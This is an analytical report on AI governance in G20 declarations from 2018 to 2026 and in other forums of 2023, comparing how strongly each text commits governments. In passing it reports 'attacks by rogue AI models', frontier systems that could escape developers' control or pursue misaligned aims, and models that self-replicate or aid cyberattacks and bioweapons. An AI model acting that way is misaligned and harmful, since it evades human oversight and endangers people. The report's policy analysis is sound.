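# AI Governance at the 2023 G20 and in International Diplomacy

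## How the G20 works and how AI reached its agenda

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which the leaders of most of the world's largest economies meet once a year to discuss economic policy and, increasingly, other subjects. They first mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in their joint texts in 2018. At a summit in New Delhi in September 2023, they promised to share AI's benefits equitably, mitigate its risks and hold further discussions on its international governance. International governance here means the rules, standards and institutions through which states, without a world government, regulate their own conduct and that of others.

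### A forum without a staff

Finance ministers and central bank governors started the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Heads of government joined in 2008, when the global banking system was failing. The members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since September 2023, the African Union. The countries are the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina in the Americas; Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Russia in Europe; China, Japan, India, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; and Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and South Africa. By the G20's own figures, its members account for around 85% of world output, over 75% of world trade and about two-thirds of the world's people. The most important feature of this membership for AI is that it includes both the United States and China. China does not belong to the Group of Seven (G7), a smaller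 group of rich democracies.

The German guide *G20 at a glance* describes the G20 as an informal forum rather than an international organisation. The G20 has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent secretariat. The country holding the one-year presidency supplies the chair, the staff work and much of the agenda. The 19 member countries, but not the two unions, are divided into five groups of at most four, and the presidency passes each year to a country from a different group. The previous, current and next presidencies form a "troika" meant to provide continuity, but priorities still change with the host. Argentina made the future of work a main theme in 2018, and South Africa chose solidarity, equality and sustainability in 2025. The United States then planned a more restricted agenda for 2026, without the usual broad round of ministerial meetings, according to *What Does the G20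 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Officials called sherpas spend the year between summits negotiating the text that the leaders will adopt. *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs, calls them the leaders' personal emissaries. Below them are working groups of officials, 13 of them under South Africa's presidency, on subjects from agriculture to tourism. Finance ministries run a separate track. The ministers for a given subject usually meet once during the year and try to agree on a declaration, and the sherpas then put a sentence or two of it in the leaders' text. In the years before 2023, AI mostly reached that text through the digital economy ministers, who also dealt with broadband, data flows and digital identity.

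The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up a paragraph. Drafters have got round this by recording disagreements in the text. At Buenos Aires in 2018 the United States would not endorse the Paris climate agreement, so the declaration has one paragraph in which the agreement's signatories recommit to it and another in which the United States repeats that it is leaving. At Bali in 2022 "most members" condemned the war in Ukraine, and the next sentence of the declaration notes that there were "other views". Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, said the leaders had debated that paragraph until midnight, according to Indonesia Business Post's *G20 Bali, Indonesia*.

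The digital ministers had not managed even that much when they met in Bali that September. Johnny Plate, the Indonesian minister who chaired the meeting, explained the outcome to his fellow ministers in *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (Plate, 2022). By his account, they had broadly agreed on every substantive digital issue before them but could not agree on what to say about Ukraine, so he issued a summary in his own name instead of a joint declaration. A G20 text on technology can therefore fail because of an unrelated dispute.

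When consensus holds, the G20 issues a leaders' declaration, a political text that no parliament ratifies and no court can apply. According to CFR, G20 agreements lack the force of international law but can shape global rules and norms. In 2008 and 2009, members agreed on spending worth $4 trillion to revive their economies. They also created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and in 2021 they agreed on a global minimum corporate tax. But spending and taxes take effect through budgets and national laws, so these promises worked because governments were willing to act on them.

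The leaders' wording distinguishes political promises from legal ones. In the G20's *Joint Statement—G-20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022), they committed to develop an "international legally binding instrument" on plastic pollution but endorsed a "voluntary and non-binding" framework for infrastructure investment. They had also used the term "non-binding" when they addressed AI in 2019.

### AI in the G20's texts, 2018 to 2022

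AI reached the G20's agenda through worries about jobs. In the 2018 Buenos Aires declaration, the leaders said they expected "transformative technologies" to bring better jobs and higher living standards, but also a difficult transition for workers, firms and governments. They endorsed a menu of policy options for the future of work that each country could use as it saw fit. The declaration mentions AI only once, at the end of a paragraph on small businesses, consumer protection and digital infrastructure, where the leaders said they would continue their work on it.

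The next year, under Japan's presidency, the G20 produced its one substantial text on AI of the period. Trade and digital economy ministers meeting in Tsukuba in June 2019 agreed on the G20 AI Principles (2019), the first such agreement in the G20, according to MIC Communication News, a bulletin of Japan's communications ministry. Three weeks later, in the G20's Osaka declaration (2019), the leaders welcomed the principles and called them non-binding.

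The G20 took its AI principles largely from a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy, had adopted a few weeks before. The G20 broadened support for them to include China, India, Russia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which are not OECD members but now endorsed much the same wording as the United States and the Europeans.

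The first section of the principles concerns "AI actors", chiefly the people and companies that build and run AI systems. It has five headings: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Under the safety principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, and those responsible should manage risks continuously throughout a system's life. The principle includes no threshold or test for what counts as unreasonable and no special provision for the most capable systems.

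The second section covers what governments should do, such as fund research, help workers and cooperate internationally. The G20 only "takes note of" this section, a weaker endorsement than it gives the section on AI actors, which it "supports". The second section includes a line about sharing AI's benefits "broadly and fairly", but it appears under the labour market and mostly concerns workers and employers. The 2019 text said little about sharing between countries, though the ministers acknowledged that the guidance for policymakers should pay special attention to including developing countries, a passage quoted in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024).

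The G20 made little progress on AI after Osaka. In July 2020 its digital economy ministers went slightly further than in 2019 by supporting both sections of the principles and each committing to advance them "in accordance with national priorities". They also observed that AI could affect critical systems, security and human rights. The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), issued from Riyadh that November, included little of this. The pandemic dominated the text. The only sentence on AI, in the paragraph on the digital economy, promised more discussion and noted a collection of examples of national policies.

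In the Rome declaration of 2021, G20 leaders pledged to advance the principles while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups, and they welcomed another set of examples of how to get such firms to adopt AI. A few paragraphs later they asked that scientific research take account of "the risks stemming from cutting-edge technologies", without naming AI. The Bali declaration of November 2022 doesn't mention AI in any of its 52 paragraphs, although one deals with automation and jobs. The digital ministers' summary mentions AI once, in a list of technologies for which employers need skilled workers.

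These texts treat AI as a branch of the digital economy. Their AI paragraphs sit under headings such as "digitalization", and the G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits, classifies the Osaka commitment the same way. The follow-up work was about adoption. The 2019 principles do cover safety, and the 2020 ministers had critical systems in mind, but the texts present risk largely as an obstacle to adoption. The leaders at Osaka said they wanted a human-centred approach so that the public would trust AI and its potential could be realised. None of the five leaders' declarations raises the possibility that some AI systems might be dangerous enough to need joint control by governments.

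G20 members did not seem to expect 2023 to be different. In the 2022 summary that Plate issued, India, the incoming presidency, set out its digital priorities for the year, which were cyber security, digital skills and public digital platforms, and did not include AI.

### What changed by mid-2023

The Bali summit ended on 16 November 2022. Two weeks later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free program that could hold a conversation, write essays and produce working computer code. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that could pass a range of professional and academic exams. Most politicians had previously read about AI in briefings, but now their staff and children were using it.

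On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another of the founders, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the strongest models.

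Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all known for criticizing large language models, responded to the March letter by arguing that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from harms companies were already causing. They also wanted regulation, but of a different kind. No laboratory paused, but the warnings had given heads of government a reason to deal with AI themselves instead of leaving it to their digital ministers. The G20 was due to meet in September, with only the Osaka principles to build on.

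### What counts as a strong agreement

In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but has long since fallen behind, so a rule written around one model's abilities soon becomes outdated. Benefit-sharing means arrangements that give countries without leading AI industries access to the gains from AI, whether as models, computing power, money or skills. This is narrower than the New Delhi wording, "equitably share its benefits", which Raina and Batra read as sharing gains in welfare, productivity and innovation broadly and fairly. Their reading leaves open who should share with whom. Capacity building, a common term in diplomacy, means help with skills, institutions and infrastructure, usually for developing countries.

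An agreement is binding if it creates a legal duty, as a treaty in force does for the states that have joined it. All other agreements are voluntary or political, however formally they are adopted. Because this distinction is too coarse for some purposes, *The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) proposes three measures of how far an agreement resembles law. Obligation is whether, and how firmly, the agreement binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much power the parties have given a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or check compliance. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another.

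World trade is a good illustration because both a treaty and a summit text cover it. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are high in obligation, precision and delegation. Members have a legal duty to keep their tariffs within agreed limits, which are set out product by product in long schedules. If a member charges more, another can bring a case before a panel, and a government that loses and still does not comply may face authorised retaliation.

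When the G20 leaders met at Osaka, the United States was blocking the appointment of appeal judges to this same dispute system. The leaders agreed that "action is necessary" regarding the system's functioning, but did not specify who should act, what they should do or by when. In December 2019, less than six months later, the appeals body had too few judges left to hear new cases. No G20 member had broken its word, because the leaders had not committed anyone to anything definite. The treaty suffered too, because delegation under a treaty lasts only as long as the parties keep it running. A government that loses before a panel can now stall the case by appealing to a body that cannot sit.

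Commitments that impose little obligation can still be effective. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose standards against money laundering the G20 regularly endorses, issues recommendations rather than treaties. But its recommendations are detailed, and assessors from other countries examine how well each government applies them. The G20 AI Principles rate low on all three measures. Four of the five carry a qualifier about "the context" and the state of the art, which leaves each country or company to judge what is appropriate, and the follow-up consisted of collecting examples of good policy.

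Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, is harder, and different kinds of evidence address different parts of it. Agreed texts show what wording every government could accept. A readout, which is a government's own summary of a meeting, shows what that government wants others to think took place. Outside monitors score compliance by whether a member did something that fits the words of a promise, which is a low bar if the words are vague. Studies of AI companies test whether firms did what they told governments they would do, and figures on chips, money and skills show who has access to AI. One has to read the law itself to know what is binding. Theory and history can help explain why states stopped where they did, but this evidence is the weakest because several explanations usually fit the same facts.

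## What the G20 declarations say about AI, from 2023 to 2026

### The New Delhi paragraph

The G20 leaders adopted their New Delhi declaration on 9 September 2023, the first day of the summit. The G20 (2023) gave AI one paragraph and three short pledges at the end of its technology chapter, after public digital systems, online security, crypto-assets, central bank digital currencies and digital tools for farmers.

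The leaders began the paragraph with the economy, writing that AI's rapid progress "promises prosperity". They said they would try to use AI for the public good while protecting people's rights and safety. They then listed eleven matters that "must be addressed" for AI to be responsible: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, biases, privacy, and data protection. The list oddly mixes faults to remove, such as biases, and rights to protect, such as privacy, with regulation, which is a means of doing both. "Must" is the strongest verb in the paragraph, but the leaders didn't say who must address these matters, so the paragraph gives no task to governments or companies.

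The New Delhi AI commitment comes in the next sentence, where the leaders promised to work together "to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Their stated aims were to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks, but they promised only to cooperate and talk. A member that attended more discussions and shared nothing would not have broken that promise. Most readers treat the aims as promises too, which is reasonable in politics, because a government that names an aim in public invites others to hold it to that aim.

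In the first of the three pledges, the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the 2019 AI principles and said they would "endeavour to share information" on using AI in the digital economy. That covers applications, but not accidents, dangerous capabilities or the results of safety tests. They also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", under which members should maximise AI's benefits but need only take its risks into account. The slash looks like a drafting compromise, since the EU, which was then finishing a general law on AI, and the United States, which had none, could both sign that wording. Finally, the leaders said they would promote responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and other areas.

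The paragraph does not address frontier AI. The leaders met just over three months after the heads of the main AI companies signed a warning about extinction from AI, yet they mentioned only "risks" and did not indicate how large these might be. They set no deadline, offered no money and gave no organization a task.

They could have done all of this, because they did it elsewhere in the same declaration. They promised to halve the digital gender gap by 2030 and set a deadline of 15 December 2023 to finish reviewing members' shares in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They created a working group on the empowerment of women. They asked the International Labour Organization and the OECD to report every year on the gap between men's and women's participation in the labour force.

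The declaration's annexes suggest why its AI paragraph is so thin. At Osaka in 2019, the leaders welcomed a full set of AI principles from their ministers. In 2023, the digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru three weeks before the summit and sent the leaders five documents, on public digital systems, security for businesses, children's online safety, training, and the comparison of digital skills. None of them has AI in its title. The sherpas probably wrote the AI paragraph late, with little to draw on except the 2019 principles.

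### AI, crypto-assets and plastics in one declaration

Two other subjects in the New Delhi declaration make good comparisons, since the same governments negotiated them in the same weeks. One is crypto-assets, such as Bitcoin, which, like AI, are a fast-moving private technology that crosses borders easily. The leaders wrote that they "endorse" the recommendations of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for regulating and supervising crypto-assets. They asked the FSB and other standard-setting bodies to promote their "effective and timely implementation" in a consistent way worldwide to avoid regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to wherever the rules are weakest. They also welcomed a shared workplan and a roadmap, and arranged for finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the roadmap in October.

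The argument about arbitrage also applies to AI, because an AI company can choose where to train and offer its models, but the leaders did not make that argument about AI.

On plastic pollution, the other comparison, the leaders said they were "determined to end" it and welcomed a UN resolution that had set up a committee to negotiate an "international legally binding instrument", with the ambition of finishing by the end of 2024. "Welcome" is weaker than the language they had used at Bali the year before, when they committed themselves to developing the instrument. Still, they had accepted that plastics should be governed by a treaty, whereas they had not said what kind of international agreement, if any, they wanted for AI.

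Obligation, precision and delegation, the three measures of how far an agreement resembles law, bring out the differences:

| Subject | What the leaders did | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Promised to promote cooperation and further discussions | Low | Low | None |
| Crypto-assets | Endorsed the FSB's recommendations and asked for their implementation | Low | Medium | Medium: the FSB and other bodies promote the recommendations but cannot enforce them |
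| Plastic pollution | Welcomed UN talks on a binding instrument | Low, though a treaty would raise it | Low on content, high on the date | Low: a committee negotiates but has no power over states |

All three score low on obligation, as does anything in a leaders' declaration. On crypto-assets, unlike AI, the leaders could point to an existing document and an organisation that would keep working on it after the summit. A finance ministry could look up the recommendations to see what the G20 expected of it, while an official looking for New Delhi's requirements on AI would find the 2019 principles and an invitation to more meetings.

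The plastics talks show that seeking a binding agreement does not guarantee one. Negotiators missed the deadline when their session in Busan ended without agreement in December 2024, and another round in Geneva failed in August 2025.

The lack of earlier work on AI explains only part of the gap between the leaders' treatment of crypto-assets and of AI. Leaders can endorse recommendations only if somebody has written them. The FSB had spent years on crypto-assets, while hardly anyone in government had thought about frontier AI before the spring of 2023. But the leaders could have asked the OECD for a yearly report on AI risks at almost no cost. The OECD had written the text on which the G20 based its AI principles, and the leaders were already asking it to report on women's employment.

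### What Modi and von der Leyen proposed

At least two of the summit's participants wanted the G20 to do more on AI. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's host, called for a global framework for crypto-assets at a business forum in New Delhi on 27 August and said AI needed a similar approach. On 10 September, in the summit's last session, he reminded the other leaders that the G20 had adopted AI principles in 2019 and said it was time to go further. He suggested a framework for responsible, "human-centric" AI governance, to which India would contribute ideas. He also wanted all countries to benefit from AI in economic development, the workforce and research.

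Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders that the makers of AI were themselves asking politicians to regulate it. She called for a global framework for AI risks and a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators would advise governments on AI's risks and benefits. The IPCC's scientists assess published research and governments approve the summaries line by line, but the panel does not make climate policy. A similar panel for AI would not have bound anyone, but it would have given the job of judging the risks to people other than the companies building AI and the governments competing over it. The New Delhi declaration does not include anything similar.

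Modi's proposal is harder to rate, because he did not describe what the framework would contain or who would run it.

The leaders had adopted the declaration the day before Modi and von der Leyen spoke, so it doesn't show that the G20 rejected these ideas. Their speeches show what each was willing to ask for in public, but they are poor evidence of what their negotiators had pushed for in private. India's results on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for such things as identity and payments, are more informative. This was a priority of the Indian presidency, and India got a voluntary framework, a welcome for its plan to build a global repository of such systems, and a mention of its proposed alliance to give poorer countries technical help and funding. A host can get a good deal into a declaration when it spends a year preparing, but India seems to have started late on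 AI.

### From Maceió to Johannesburg, 2024 and 2025

Brazil's presidency took over the discussions promised in New Delhi. It addressed the disputes over Ukraine and Gaza in its own separate statements so that ministers could agree on everything else. The digital economy ministers reached agreement in Maceió in September 2024, after two years in which part or all of their results had come out as a chair's summary. They made AI one of four main subjects, along with internet access, digital government and the integrity of online information, and treated AI mainly as a way to promote sustainable development and reduce inequality.

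In Rio de Janeiro that November, the leaders kept the New Delhi language on human rights, transparency and human oversight largely intact. They added a passage recognising a role for the United Nations, alongside other forums, in AI cooperation and calling for capacity building in developing countries. They also wrote more about AI at work, including its risks to workers' rights. These additions made the idea of sharing AI's benefits somewhat more concrete, but the leaders still did not say who would pay or by when. They went no further than in 2023 on the dangers of the most capable systems. Joe Biden represented the United States in Rio, and the declaration is the last G20 leaders' text on AI that the country has agreed to.

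South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. This gave AI a higher status in the G20, where the digital economy group had mostly handled it until then. But the task force was a temporary group of officials that could discuss and recommend, and it had no authority to check what any member did.

It also worked largely without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The United States boycotted South Africa's G20 from the beginning and skipped the ministers' preparatory meetings, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The US government objected to the South African themes of solidarity, equality and sustainability and to an agenda that included climate change and global inequality. The leaders of China, Russia, Nigeria, Mexico and Argentina were also absent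 when the summit opened in Johannesburg on 22 November, though their governments sent other representatives.

The US government had argued that the summit could produce only a chair's statement without its consent. South Africa issued a leaders' declaration anyway, and Argentina said it could not endorse it. The AI passages covered rights, accountability and oversight, as earlier declarations had, and welcomed an initiative to develop AI in Africa.

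The dispute over the label mattered because a chair's statement, unlike a consensus text, gives the host's version of what the others said and commits no other government. In New Delhi the leaders had promised that the G20 would go on working "on the basis of consensus, with all members participating on an equal footing". By that standard, the Johannesburg text is a consensus only among the governments that joined it. It is reasonable evidence of what China, India, the Europeans and the African Union would accept on AI, but not of what the United States would accept.

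### Chapel Hill and the Carolina Principles

The presidency then went to the United States. In November 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) quoted a US Treasury spokesman who named economic growth, deregulation and energy abundance as the pillars of the US presidency and called for a "back-to-basics approach". The newspaper also quoted an unnamed delegate who thought that, at worst, other countries could "lay low" for a year and resume their work later. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* lists removing regulatory burdens as the first of the three themes that the presidency eventually adopted.

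G20 innovation ministers discussed AI at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Shortly before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development" (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, called this a clever procedural move because Washington was trying to stop anyone from creating a body that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in person and Elon Musk by video.

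The ministers produced two texts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes both as agreed by consensus, which makes them stronger evidence than a chair's statement would be. It is unclear whether every G20 member agreed. Each text is in the name of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which covers only those who attended, and President Trump had announced the previous November that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, however, claimed the support of every G20 nation.

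In their joint statement, the ministers of the G20 (2026) asked members to make their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over how they govern new technologies, while "allowing for engagement" in talks with other countries. In 2023 the leaders had said they would work together to promote discussions on international governance. The ministers in 2026 described governance as a national matter and allowed for international discussions, but no longer promised to promote them.

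The leaders in New Delhi reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles, while the ministers at Chapel Hill wrote only that they "acknowledge" them as part of the G20's earlier work. The ministers left out several of the eleven concerns listed in 2023, including explainability, human oversight, ethics and biases. They kept privacy and data protection, but referred to "fundamental freedoms" instead of human rights. They used "secure" and "trustworthy" repeatedly but "safety" only once, in a passage on how AI could help compare product-testing data between trading partners. They also wrote that consumers would decide, through "free market competition", which AI models suit them best. This approach to governance offers little to people harmed by a model that someone else uses.

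The language on benefit-sharing also shrank. The ministers wrote that they would ensure "the benefits of innovation are widely shared", but, as in 2019, the line appears in a passage on workers. In one sentence about cooperation between countries on skills and on what they called the AI Prosperity Objectives, they used the word "voluntary" three times.

The second text, the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, lists 24 aims in three parts, on research, commercialisation and adoption. It is more precise than the New Delhi paragraph. For example, governments aim to simplify the paperwork for research grants, speed up permits for pilot projects and set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a firm is exempt from some rules. But every item comes under the words "we aim to", and no third party is assigned to check progress. The principles apply to emerging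 technologies in general and do not mention AI by name.

In the third part of the G20 principles, the ministers said they would apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", so that, say, a medical regulator would deal with AI in medicine. They would limit any new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle, and would weigh the drawbacks of delaying a useful technology. Press reports went further than the text. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a story by the news agency Bloomberg published in The Star, correctly says that the principles call for a sector-specific approach, but adds that they call on G20 countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance".

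Neither the principles nor the ministers' joint statement contains the second half of the claim, a request to avoid new regulators, national or international. The ministers plainly allowed for new rules where there are gaps, and a government could reasonably decide that frontier AI is such a gap and that no existing agency has the expertise to fill it. It could even cite national sovereignty to defend that decision. One could still argue that the request is implied, because a government that relies on existing frameworks will seldom need a new agency. The most likely explanation for the report is that someone confused what the White House had said it wanted with what the ministers signed.

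The United States held the chair, had the drafting staff and had publicly declared its aim, but it still did not get the sentence it wanted. Another member may have objected. The EU would have had good reason to, since its AI Act is in force and depends on regulators to apply it. The American drafters also may not have insisted, because their own government was divided. Curi reported that week that the administration had finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before their release. The administration was also debating a regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, so it was asking other countries to refrain from a step it had not ruled out at home. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed any new regulator because a "thicket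 of laws" already applied to AI.

The ministers also did not write about the events that were worrying some of them. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, but that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries", The Star reported. In the same week, according to Stan, the chair of the FSB warned G20 finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The finance side of the G20 had a standing body to issue such warnings, as it did for crypto-assets in 2023.

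### The Miami summit

The G20 leaders will next meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family. As of 6 December, they have not agreed on a declaration. The ministers who met at Chapel Hill planned to submit the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption. Adoption would give the principles more political weight, but they would still not be legally binding.

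It is unclear how much else the leaders will say about AI. In late November, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reported that local experts thought it might be a major topic. But AI was not among the American priorities that two delegates described to Patrick (2026), for *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, after the sherpas met in Washington at the end of June. They said the United States wanted to confine the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", and to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. Both delegates were anonymous and evidently annoyed, so their account should be treated with some caution, but it fits the narrow agenda that Sidiropoulos described in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* after the Johannesburg summit. If the United States succeeds in removing the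 language on poverty reduction, there will probably be little room for a passage on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

There may also be no consensus text that could mention AI. A meeting of G20 ministers in Atlanta at the end of October, hosted by the US secretary of state, closed without a joint communiqué, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026). On 4 December Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for G20 affairs, said the draft declaration was at an advanced stage but members still disagreed over trade. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) carried his remarks and cited a newspaper report that the United States was seeking acceptance for several trade restrictions. An unrelated dispute had already prevented the digital ministers from agreeing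 on a joint text at Bali in 2022.

### How far wording reveals intentions

A consensus text shows what the least willing government would accept, but not which government that was. In 2023 at least two participants, the host and the president of the European Commission, wanted more than the "further discussions" in the New Delhi declaration. Without the earlier drafts, it is unclear whether the United States, China or another participant resisted stronger wording, or whether the sherpas ran out of time.

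Governments can also agree on a phrase while disagreeing about its meaning. China, Russia, the EU and the United States all accepted the words "national sovereignty" at Chapel Hill, but each could defend them to its own public on different grounds. The United States treated them as an argument against international regulators. The EU could read them as protection for its AI Act, which the Trump administration had been pressing it to soften along with its other digital rules. China has long used the language of sovereignty to resist outside interference in how it controls technology.

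Changes in wording are better evidence of what governments want than the wording itself. Diplomats start from the last agreed text because every member has already accepted it, so a familiar verb may remain out of habit, while a new one usually means that a government asked for it and the others did not block it. Two such changes are the shift from promoting discussions on international governance to "allowing for" them, and the demotion of the AI Principles from a commitment to an acknowledgement. The comparison calls for some caution because leaders wrote the first text and innovation ministers wrote the second, under a host with strong views. If the leaders in Miami agree on a paragraph about AI, it can be compared more directly with the one from New Delhi.

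## What the other forums of 2023 agreed

When the G20 leaders promised "further discussions on international governance for AI" in September 2023, other governments and organisations had already begun them. Between July and December, the UN Security Council, the BRICS countries, China, the UN Secretary-General, the G7, a new summit at Bletchley Park in England and the Global Partnership on AI all took up the subject. None wrote a binding rule. They differed in who took part and how plainly they described the dangers.

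### The UN, BRICS and China, July to October

The UN Security Council, whose 15 members deal with threats to international peace, held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France attended as permanent members, but India and the EU had no seats. *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (Security Council Report, 2023) had predicted no formal outcome, and the Council adopted no text, so the speeches are the only evidence of what governments thought. *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* (United Nations) summarises them.

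Two invited experts gave the starkest warnings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a system that helps people understand biology could also help them build biological weapons, and that no standards existed for testing such systems. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of a risk of human extinction and proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI. Most of the diplomats limited themselves to disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. China's representative wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI, and the American representative promoted a political declaration on the military use of AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went further, warning of possible catastrophe and calling for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI.

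The meeting did not create a working group. Russia's representative objected that the General Assembly already discussed autonomous weapons, so the Council would be duplicating the Assembly's work. Several speakers pointed to other forums. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said his country would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn, and Japan's minister described the work of the G7.

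BRICS, then a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Johannesburg in August. Xi Jinping, China's president, said on 23 August that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, an existing research body. He wanted the study group to help members exchange information, fend off risks and develop widely accepted standards. He did not name any particular risk or set a date, but India and China had both agreed to the plan two and a half weeks before the G20 summit.

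On 18 October Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China did not have to negotiate the wording because the proposal was its own. The initiative claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China the day before.

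The Chinese initiative also covers safety. China proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, said that AI must always remain under human control, and warned of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China had signed the G20's much vaguer text less than six weeks earlier. The contrast is only weak evidence that China was not the government that kept the New Delhi wording vague, because supporting talks about an institution commits a government to very little.

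António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served as individuals (*About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, United Nations), so they could not commit their governments. Guterres gave them a year to recommend how the world should govern AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024) discusses bias, surveillance, disinformation, autonomous weapons and energy use, and notes that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control it fully. Its recommendations include a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It stops short of recommending an international AI agency.

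### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in that city in May 2023. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The EU takes part in the G7, but China and India are not members.

The code has 11 points. Developers should test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. They should look for specific dangers, including models that can carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves, train other models or help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This list was probably the most precise description of frontier risks in any intergovernmental text that year.

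The code is voluntary and applies to companies, so the G7 governments promised little about their own conduct. They did say they would work on ways to monitor use of the code, and companies began publishing reports under it in 2025.

### Bletchley Park

The British government invited 27 other countries and the EU to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and India all came. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced general-purpose models and some narrow systems that could cause similar harm.

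They then said that people might deliberately misuse such systems, or that developers might lose control of a system whose aims do not match human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the G20 leaders had written only of "risks".

Much of the rest of the Bletchley Declaration comes from the G20's New Delhi paragraph on AI, though Bletchley adds a long passage on frontier AI. It lists the G20 leaders' eleven concerns in the same order, but changes "biases" to "bias mitigation", which makes more sense, and softens "must be addressed" to "needs to be addressed". It also keeps the "pro-innovation" approach.

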